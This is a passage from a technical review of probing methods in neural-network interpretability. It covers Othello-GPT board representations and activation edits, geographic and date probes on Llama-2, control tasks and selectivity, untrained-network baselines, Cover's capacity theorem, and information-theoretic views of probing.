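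This also roughly accounts for the 75% ceiling. A linear probe can still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones, and about 47% of squares are empty across a game. A probe that made this distinction perfectly and guessed the colour of each piece would score 47 + 53/2, or 73.5%.

In hindsight, the relative labels are the natural ones for this task, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the mover and which to the opponent, regardless of colour. Nanda and colleagues also found that some parts of the attention layers read only from the current player's earlier moves and others only from the opponent's.

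Their reported baseline of 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network is hard to believe, though, because always guessing "empty" would score higher. Li and colleagues' equivalent figure of about 73%, for black and white labels, is a more credible estimate of how accurate a linear probe is on an untrained network.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for the relative labels, from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last, and finds that the probe works even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. In their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues use this case to show that whether a representation looks linear can depend on which quantity is probed.

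### Editing the board

Both teams then tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board state when it predicts moves. Li and colleagues took an unfinished game and chose a new state for one square, for example changing the disc on E6 from white to black. The rules of Othello determine which moves would be legal on the altered board. If the network uses its representation of the board, editing that representation to match the altered board should make it predict those moves.

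They ran the game through the network up to a chosen layer and took the activation **x** at the last move. They then changed it in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the non-linear probe's loss with the altered board as the correct answer, and α is the step size. Unlike in training, the probe's weights stay fixed and the activation changes until the probe's output matches the new board. A single edit was not enough, because later layers also use the activations at earlier moves, which still reflected the original board. In one case they traced, the next layer restored the original disc. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

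The score for an edit is the number of illegal moves among the network's top N predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the network could not have seen such boards in training.

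Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn to see which ones affected the probability of a given move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the step-by-step search with a single addition. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream at each layer. They also tested removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

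| Edit | Errors with no edit | Errors with non-linear probe | Errors with linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

So the linear directions can change the network's predictions at least as well as the non-linear probe can. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for whether the latest move had flipped a disc. Subtracting it reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a weaker but still clear effect.

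The network probably has other ways to find legal moves besides using its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probes gave the whole board correctly, and the earliest layer at which the network's predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. One possible reason is that most empty squares are legal moves by then, so a simpler rule may be enough. Even so, editing the board representation in the second half of the game cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

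The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board is much stronger than the evidence that AlphaZero represents chess concepts, because editing Othello-GPT's activations changed its output in ways that could be predicted from the rules of the game.

### Later tests of the Othello result

Recent work mostly supports the linear finding and makes the first linear result look even weaker. Garg built a baseline that predicts the board from the move list without working out any flips. It used which squares had been played, by whom and how long ago, and reached 80% accuracy. When he reran the black-and-white experiment, the linear probe scored 74%, below this baseline. With relative labels, a linear probe reached 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Since the baseline ignores flips, which are the hard part of tracking an Othello board, this is good evidence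 that the network computes them.

*MetaOthello* (2026) extends the finding to transformers trained on several versions of Othello with different rules. Linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" for each version, but less accurately than in networks trained on a single version.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, avoided probes because they can pick up spurious correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time when trained on the full set of random games. They then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and found that the models' activations were very similar once mapped. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence than probes gave that the models represent the board. That seems doubtful, because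 the models could resemble each other just from having learned from the same kind of move lists. A match between two models is also weaker evidence than an edit that changes a model's moves.

A more serious challenge is that the network trained on human games does not treat the same board as the same state when it arises from different move orders, as Vafa and colleagues showed in work cited by *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). The network may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones also makes most of its games invalid.

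Cao and colleagues conclude from this that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and probes can decode the board from it almost perfectly, even though it is probably memorising sequence statistics. But Li and colleagues' version of this network predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and non-linear probes got at least 9.4% of squares wrong, so neither result was near-perfect. It is safer to conclude that results from the network trained on 20 million random games don't carry over to one trained on far fewer human games.

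Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on the network trained on random games could separate legal moves from illegal ones. The probes also separated three kinds of illegal move from each other: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and playing out of turn. The directions for "legal" and "illegal" were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.83, as one would expect of two probes trained on opposite labels.

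Without using labels, they also measured how far the activation moved from one turn to the next and looked for a change around the illegal move. This gave an AUROC of about 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that trapped nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. The low score for occupied squares is surprising, since detecting such a move usually requires only noticing that a token has appeared before. They did not test whether editing these activations would make the network play illegal moves, leaving that to future work.

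A standard linear probe for the board has 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, one for each state of each square, and does not capture anything shared between "mine" on A1 and "mine" on A2. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that combines a learned vector for each square with a learned vector for each state. It also reached 99% accuracy, with 57.5% as many weights. Edits based on this probe brought the errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. However, the researchers tried ten edit strengths, from 0.25 to 2.5, on every test case, which makes a near-zero error easier to reach than with one fixed strength.

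*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises researchers' current understanding that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses that representation to predict legal moves. The endgame results suggest that this account fits much of the game, though perhaps not all of it.

### Places and dates

Unlike an Othello move list, which determines the board, a place name does not contain its coordinates, so a language model that represents them must have learned them from other text. The latitude probes described earlier come from a study by Gurnee and Tegmark that used six datasets, three of places and three of dated items (people, works and headlines). The table gives the R² of their linear probes on the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, and the R² that Garg obtained from spelling alone. The last column gives the largest model's improvement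 over spelling as a share of the maximum possible improvement.

| Dataset | Spelling alone | Smallest model | Largest model | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 86% |
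| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 54% |

The probe's score of 0.89 for songs, films and books is better evidence that the network represents dates than its 0.83 for historical figures, because it depends much less on spelling. You can infer a good deal about when a person lived from the spelling of their name, but little about a work's date from the spelling of its title, at least in this dataset, where the test set contains only creators who do not appear in the training set.

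Spelling is only one kind of clue. A probe could also assemble its map from separate country directions, as Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out, and it is easy to see how well that could work. Suppose that latitudes around the world have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and that places within a single country typically have a standard deviation of 5. A probe that gave every place the average latitude of its country would have an R² of

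1 − 5²/25² = 0.96

These numbers are invented, but they show that a probe can get a high R² on a world map without any information about where a place lies within its country. The tests on held-out countries therefore matter more than the overall R², and they gave only weak evidence that the network represents location more precisely than by country.

New York City is a harder test because knowing a place's country doesn't help locate it within the city. The equivalent clues are borough names and address numbers, which often appear in the place names. Garg notes that when Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole boroughs, their probes did only slightly better than chance. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form maps of cities, since the largest model scored best. Garg replies that a larger model may instead make better use of the borough names and numbers.

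*More than Correlation* trained some probes to minimise errors in latitude and longitude, and others to minimise the distance over the Earth's surface between the predicted place and the true one. The second measure is sensible because a degree of longitude at 60 degrees north covers only half the distance that it does at the equator. The probes trained on distance also had low errors on new places, which the researchers take as a sign that the models have a spatial world model that goes deeper than coordinates. But the result adds little to the original finding, because the distance between two places follows entirely from their coordinates, so a probe that predicts coordinates well will also do well on distance.

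All of these language models date from 2023 or earlier. Garg's 2026 analysis reuses the published Llama-2 scores, so it corrects how the old results were interpreted but doesn't show how well current models represent places.

### Hidden parameters and physical quantities

Scientists often want to know whether a network has inferred the quantities that produced its training data. This is easiest to test on data that the researchers generated themselves, because they know those quantities exactly. Garg's small transformers, for example, combined the results of several simulated studies into one estimate of an effect. Each study had its own margin of error, but the true effect also varied from study to study by an amount that the network's input did not include. To weight the studies correctly, the network had to infer that amount from how widely their results scattered.

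On the largest of these networks, probes predicted the hidden amount of variation with an R² of 0.64, which is 84% of the 0.76 that the best possible prediction from the input would have reached. Predictions from the margins of error alone would have scored zero. Garg used whichever of several linear and non-linear regressions worked best, but linear regression alone gave almost the same result. This shows that a network can infer a hidden parameter, but not that it uses the parameter in its estimate.

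With real data, the floor is often much higher. Garg also probed scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how much a gene's activity truly varies from cell to cell. The probe reached an R² of 0.81 in one set of human cells and 0.57 in another. But the amount of measurement behind each cell's data alone predicted the quantity with an R² of 0.60 in the first set and 0.13 in the second. Of what could be recovered from the data above this floor, the probe recovered similar shares, 57% in the first set and 52% in the second.

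TabPFN is a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Garg studied a version that had been trained further to predict the energy gap between a molecule's highest orbital containing electrons and its lowest empty orbital. Many pairs of energy levels have the same gap, so the training did not directly require the network to represent either level.

| Energy level | Basic molecular properties alone | Probe on activations | With detailed geometry |
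|---|---|---|---|
| Highest occupied orbital | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Lowest empty orbital | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The probes scored higher than basic properties such as composition, size and charge could alone, and recovered 69% and 82% of what the molecule's detailed geometry adds. But the basic properties alone could achieve most of each raw score.

Video models are harder to probe because videos rarely come with exact labels for the forces, angles and speeds in them. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) studied V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video by predicting its own activations for hidden parts of a clip. Liu used a codebook of eight vectors, trained without labels, instead of a linear probe. Replacing each activation with the number of the nearest vector turned each clip into a series of symbols. Liu then compared how often each symbol appeared in clips of paired actions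 that differed in the angle of a grasp, the shape of an object or the timing of a movement.

The symbol frequencies differed in all three comparisons. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁴), but they were small. The symbols carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about which action a clip showed. Liu compares this with 3 bits, the most that eight symbols could carry. If the two actions are equally common, a fairer comparison is the 1 bit needed to tell them apart, and the symbols carried at most about 12% of that.

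Liu argues that the small differences reflect a compact core of physical structure that the model uses for many actions. They could equally mean that the codebook was too coarse, especially as only five of its eight vectors were used regularly. Freezing the model also doesn't guarantee that the symbols reflect what it has learned, although Liu suggests it does. Clips of different actions usually also differ in background and colour, and an untrained network would pass on some of those differences.

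Liu describes the actions as proxies for physical quantities and leaves direct control of those quantities to later work. Controlling the angle of a grasp, for example, would mean filming the same hand and object against the same background and changing only the angle.

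## When is a high score the probe's own work?

A linear probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with what the network learned in training, and some of that fit carries over to held-out data. Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with the score a similar probe gets on meaningless labels, on an untrained network, or without any network.

### How many labellings can a probe fit?

A probe with two weights and a constant could fit nearly any two-class labels for the four activations worked by hand earlier, whether or not the labels mean anything. There are 16 ways to sort four points in a plane into two classes, and a straight line can produce 14 of them as long as no three of the points lie on one line. For those activations, which stood for the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, the only two labellings that no line can produce are those that put 10 and 30 in one class and 20 and 40 in the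 other.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the general count. For N points and a probe with d adjustable numbers, including the constant, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can produce is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. For four points and three adjustable numbers, this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. In more dimensions it rules out similar coincidences.

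Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Suppose a boundary separates N points and someone adds another. If the boundary can pass through the new point without changing the other labels, a slight shift either way gives the new point either label, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise it stays as one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so the number of labellings that double is C(N, d−1), and

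C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

Going from three points to four in a plane, this gives 8 + 6 = 14.

If activations have 4,096 dimensions, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers and can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position. With more points, the share of labellings it can fit falls slowly at first and then very fast. The share is about 98% at 8,000 points, exactly half at 8,194 and about 1% at 8,400. Because the halfway point is at twice the number of weights, Cover puts the capacity of a linear classifier at two points per weight. A penalty on large weights keeps real probes below this limit, but high accuracy on the training examples is still almost no evidence about the network.

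### What held-out data misses

Testing on held-out data reveals the simplest kind of memorising. If every example has its own random label, the training labels carry no information about the test labels, so the probe can only get test examples right by chance.

Cover also calculated how often a new point is ambiguous, meaning that some boundaries that fit the training data put it in one class and others put it in the other. When the labels are random but a boundary can fit them, and the number of weights is large, nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are more than two training examples per weight. At four examples per weight, about a third still are. So a good held-out score requires some regularity that links the test examples to the training examples.

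But that regularity does not have to come from anything the network has learned. Most words in a tagged corpus appear in both the training and the test data, as the sentences about Paris did in the earlier example. A probe that can tell which word the network is processing can therefore learn each word's usual tag.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a 2019 blog post, illustrates the problem with an invented language whose words belong to three classes, Q, R and S. The network has learned to separate Q from the other two classes, but not R from S. If the activations also identify each word, a probe can memorise which words are R and which are S. The probe will then score well on all three classes, which hides the network's failure to separate R from S.

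### A random tag for every word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), the paper behind that post, Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise in this way. Their control task for parts of speech uses the same 45 tags as the real task. For each word type (distinct word), they drew one tag at random, with common tags more likely, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word.

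| Word | The | cat | ran | quickly | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | past-tense verb | adverb | full stop |
| Control tag | 10 | 37 | 10 | 15 | 3 |

In "The dog ran after!", "the" and "ran" would again have tag 10. No network could have learned these tags in training, because they did not exist yet. A probe can learn them, but only one word at a time, since the tag of "cat" does not help predict the tag of "dog". Its highest expected accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus correct guesses by chance on the rest.

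Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still present it as the way to check whether a high score reflects the probe's capacity.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on activations from 39,832 sentences in the Penn Treebank, a hand-tagged corpus. They took the activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent layers, which process a sentence one word at a time. The table shows their results with default settings and with two attempts to limit memorising.

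| Probe | Setting | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, adding the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones, so the gain on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also learned arbitrary tags, getting 71% of them right on new sentences, so its score on the real tags may partly reflect its own capacity to learn.

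### Which limits on the probe helped

The most effective limit on probes for part-of-speech tags was a bottleneck. A rank-10 linear probe reduces each activation to ten numbers, then computes all 45 tag scores from them. This barely lowers accuracy on real tags, because words with the same tag have a lot in common. Accuracy falls much more when every word in the vocabulary is assigned a tag at random, because there is no such pattern to use. Cutting a non-linear probe's hidden units from the default 1,000 to ten has the same effect.

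Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part-of-speech tags, since a probe can learn a general rule from fewer examples than it needs to memorise a vocabulary. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised selectivity too, but only at certain strengths.

Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It made the linear probe somewhat more selective but did not reliably help the non-linear ones. Researchers normally use such methods to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. That gap is a poor measure of memorisation here, because a probe that memorises a tag for "cat" can use it equally well in test sentences.

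Their second task was to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically, as "the" depends on "bill" in "the bill". The control version randomly assigned each word type one of three heads: the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3% of the real heads and 93.0% of the control heads, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix of weights, found 89.0% and 82.4%, a selectivity of 6.6. Dropout raised that to 16.7, while training on less data noticeably lowered accuracy on the real heads.

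There is no standard setting that makes a probe selective. Selectivity is also hard to compare across tasks, because memorising one of three rules for each word is much easier than memorising one of 45 tags.

### Two layers change places

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers again and added a version of ELMo whose recurrent layers had random weights. These are the results for the linear probe.

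| Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on the first layer are 0.6 points more accurate than probes on the second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input.

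This doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better. It scored lower on both tasks, and a layer can become more selective just by retaining less information about which word it is processing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* claims only that the result reopens the question. That seems right, so a 0.6-point difference in accuracy is too small to rank the layers.

### Networks that have learned nothing

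Another comparison is with an untrained network. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained recurrent networks on several tasks, including language modelling and translation, and compared them with a network whose weights were drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1. They probed all the networks for parts of speech, using probes with one hidden layer, and varied the amount of tagged data used to train the probes. As a further baseline, they gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data. In the accuracies below, the trained network is a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

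| Tagged data used | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

When the probe is trained on all the tagged data, training the network appears to add only about three points to the probe's score. With 1% of the data, it adds twenty points, and the probe on the untrained network does worse than the simple list of usual tags.

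A probe can score well on an untrained network because the network still passes on information about the words it receives. It assigns each word a random vector with hundreds of entries, and such vectors are almost never alike. The random layers above scramble these vectors without making different inputs identical. The resulting activation works like a code for the current word and its neighbours. A probe can learn which codes go with which tags if it has enough tagged examples, but a small training set contains too few of the codes.

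Zhang and Bowman tested this by training probes to identify a nearby word from a single activation, choosing among roughly 1,000 fairly common words. Probes on the untrained network did better than probes on any trained one. So the trained networks' advantage in tagging cannot come from activations that preserve more information about the surrounding words. That advantage is good evidence that training organised the activations in a way that suits grammar.

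A trained network can also score below the random baseline and still have learned something. Zhang and Bowman's autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input sentence, did worse than the untrained network when the probes were trained on all the tagged data, but better when the probes were trained on only 1% of it.

An "untrained" baseline can still contain trained parts. Hewitt and Liang randomised ELMo's recurrent layers but kept its trained word vectors, so comparing ELMo with this baseline isolates what it learned about context. A probe with a hidden layer predicted the real part-of-speech tags with 97.1% accuracy from the baseline and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned nothing useful about parts of speech.

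### Scores without a network

Both the list of usual tags and Garg's spelling predictor for place names are input-only baselines, which involve no network. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used one when they probed the Pythia language models for whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Always guessing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time. Guessing from only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, so a probe that scored 85% would have shown very little.

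In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used a more demanding baseline, fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector learned from large amounts of text. They compared it with BERT, whose activations also reflect context, in eleven languages. Their probes predicted parts of speech better with BERT than with fastText in only five of those languages. BERT's advantage was larger for predicting the grammatical relation between a word and its head, but they describe the gain as modest, at most 12%.

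That 12% is a share of the total uncertainty about the label, most of which fastText had already removed. In English, the total was 4.48 bits. The probe on fastText left 1.00 bit and the probe on BERT left 0.45, so BERT more than halved the uncertainty left by the fastText baseline.

The table sets out what each comparison can rule out.

| Control | If the real score is clearly higher, it is not explained by | What could still explain it |
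|---|---|---|
| Random label for each example | chance, or choosing the best of many layers | memorised words |
| Random label for each word type | an ability to fit arbitrary labels for words equally well | other cues, or words' usual labels |
| Untrained weights | the input and the network's architecture | surface features that training made easier to read |
| Input-only features | the features in the baseline | features the researcher left out |

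Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another. The linear probe's 97.2% on ELMo is 26 points above its score on random tags, but only about 7 points above the 89.9% that Zhang and Bowman got on the same corpus by assigning each word its usual tag. Usual tags are easier to learn than random ones because similar words tend to share them. Subtracting the score on random tags therefore doesn't remove everything that word identity contributes to the score on real tags.

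A recent alternative avoids training a probe. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) point out in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* that probes can be accurate even on random features, so they instead estimate how many dimensions a random projection of the activations needs before a flat boundary can separate the two classes. In a model solving logic problems step by step, each intermediate result became easy to separate just before the model wrote it down and then much harder, but a linear probe's accuracy stayed high long afterwards.

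This measure does not depend on how the probe is trained, but it needs a reference point. By Cover's result, 256 unstructured points with random labels need about 128 dimensions to be linearly separable, so with 256 problems the measure is informative only if it is well below 128. Even then, the classes may be separable because of a surface feature of the text rather than something the model computed.

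### Controls for latitude

A continuous quantity has no tags to randomise, but researchers can shuffle its values. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed several language models for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. They trained the same probes on shuffled coordinates ten times and reported

error reduction = 1 − (error on real values) / (average error on shuffled values)

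A score of 0 means the probe did no better with the real coordinates than with shuffled ones, and 1 means no error. Linear probes scored from 0.36 for GPT-2 to 0.56 for the larger BERT model. Word2Vec, a set of fixed word vectors, scored 0.50, higher than every language model except the larger BERT. The probes' average errors ranged from about 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so they could get the continent roughly right but not much more.

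This formula can give too high a score to a probe that overfits. Suppose always guessing the average gives a squared error of 100, and the probe's error on the real values is 80, so its R² is 0.2. If the same probe overfits the shuffled values so badly that its error on them is 160, the error reduction is 0.5. Reporting R² as well is safer.

Shuffling also doesn't test whether the probe has memorised names unless the names recur. A researcher could build a closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task by giving each city a random latitude drawn from the list of real ones. Paris, for example, might get 34.6 degrees south in every sentence that mentions it. Some of those sentences would go in the training data and others in the test data. Selectivity is then the R² on the real latitudes minus the R² on the random ones. If most names occur only once, the researcher could instead assign a random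 latitude to each distinct last token, since many place names share an ending.

Wang and colleagues probed Pythia for how common a token or short sequence of tokens is in a large text, and gave each one a random value as a control. The training and test data contained different tokens and sequences, so memorizing the random values did not help the control probe on the test data, and its R² was negative throughout. Selectivity is the real R² minus the control R², so a negative control R² makes it higher than the probe's own score. If the real R² is 0.89 and the control R² is −0.05, for example, selectivity is 0.94. In such cases, the real R² is the better number to report.

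*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, argues that control tasks don't apply when the training and test data share no words. That is correct for memorised words, but the paper goes too far in concluding that such a split, with a simple probe, ensures that the results reflect what the activations contain rather than superficial memorising. Unseen words still share letters, endings and typical lengths with the training words. Garg's spelling predictor worked on places it had never encountered, so a split by word also needs an input-only baseline.

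### Does selectivity measure anything besides memorising?

Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns a word's tag if the word occurred in the training data and the most common tag otherwise. If 3% of test words are new and the most common tag is right for a tenth of them, this method is 1 − 0.03 × 0.9 = 97.3% accurate with no learned weights. A control task also removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same tag in the control task. Selecting probes for selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language involves a good deal of it.

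Their description of the task is accurate, but the task can still be useful. A researcher testing whether a network distinguishes nouns from verbs has good reason to worry that the probe may have learned the distinction word by word. But selectivity can't show in general whether a probe is trustworthy, because word identity is only one of the cues a probe can exploit. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, a non-linear probe often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Dataproducts", as plural. They suspect that it combined separate signs of being plural and being a name. A probe can apply a cue like that to words that weren't in its training data, so a control for memorised words would not detect it.

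Success on the control task is also probably not due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which replaces the probe with a prompt to the language model, reports 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make prompting the least selective of the methods compared, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper therefore questions whether random tags isolate the probe's contribution. Similarly, in Hewitt and Liang's results, the same kind of linear probe got 71.2% of random tags right on one of the two ELMo layers and 65.2% on the other, so the score depended on how easily the probe could identify the word from the activations.

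For quantities that depend mainly on context, the control can be easier than the real task. Wang and colleagues probed for how far each word is from its head and how deep it lies in the sentence's grammatical structure. Selectivity was negative for both quantities at all 19 points in training they examined, in both Pythia models, because a word's identity was easier to read than its place in the structure. Yet selectivity for both rose steadily during training. The control probes' scores barely changed, so the rise came almost entirely from better predictions of the real labels.

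## Should a probe be as simple or as strong as possible?

Controls such as random tags favour simple probes, which have less capacity to memorise. Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers who want to measure how much information activations contain about a quantity should instead use the strongest probe they can train, because a weak probe underestimates the amount. Their argument is sound, but it also implies that this is a poor aim, because the true amount is usually the same at every layer.

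### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues define probing as estimating the mutual information between a quantity T, such as a word's part of speech, and an activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T), the entropy, is the average number of bits it takes to specify the quantity. H(T | R) is the number of bits still missing for someone who knows the activation and makes perfect use of it. Researchers can't compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit on it. If q(t | r) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, its average loss, −log₂ q(t | r), is at least H(T | R), so

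I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average loss)

For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits on test data, so BERT's activations contain at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would give a lower bound of only 3.11 bits, which is also true but less informative. On this view, a probe that learns the task has found information in the activations, so there is no reason to restrict it. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks of varying depth and width, and kept the one that did best on validation data.

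### Why a perfect probe cannot tell layers apart

By the data-processing inequality, a network cannot add information about T to what the sentence S already contains. Pimentel and colleagues point out that it need not lose any either. Suppose that no two sentences produce the same activations. Then some function can recover the sentence from the activations, and applying the inequality twice gives

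I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

This was a plausible assumption in 2020 and has since been proved for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right kind behind most current language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues show in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They also found no two prompts that shared an activation in billions of comparisons on six models, and wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from one layer's activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) therefore treats recovering the text as a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to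 compute efficiently.

The proof assumes exact numbers, whereas computers round them, and it doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions. But it does hold for random weights, so an untrained transformer contains as much information about parts of speech as a trained one, and a perfect probe would score the same on both.

Pimentel and colleagues question probing itself, because a perfect probe would measure how far a sentence determines its words' parts of speech, which is a fact about the language, not the network. Comparing BERT with a control based on word types wouldn't solve this. They found that BERT held at most 12% more information than the control, but with perfect probes that difference would only measure how much the rest of the sentence adds once the word is known.

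However, Pimentel and colleagues' own results show that the probes were far from perfect. BERT's activations identify the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information as a fixed vector for that word. Yet in Turkish the best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, while the best probe on fastText's fixed vectors left 0.23. They attribute such results to the difficulty of learning from limited data. So even the strongest of 50 probes was partly measuring how hard the information is to extract. They call for a proper definition of ease of extraction, and warn that counting a probe's layers is not enough, since one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function.

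Unlimited strength causes the same problem when researchers edit activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that match a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching function can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, even randomly initialised language models matched the proposed algorithm perfectly. As training progressed, simpler functions were enough for a perfect match, so the required complexity was informative even though the score was not.

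### Information that a limited probe can use

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the data-processing argument but conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. They build on Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), who, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the predictor to a chosen family V, such as all linear probes:

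I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach using the activation, and H_V(T) is the lowest that any can reach without the activation. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For linear regression with a suitable fixed error variance, usable information equals R² times the variance of the quantity, so an ordinary R² is a measure of usable information.

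Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network computes. For example, the colour of an Othello disc is the product of m (whose disc it is) and t (whose turn it is). Suppose a layer stores m and t separately and all four combinations are equally common. The best linear probe can do no better than chance at predicting the colour, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies m and t and stores the result, the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

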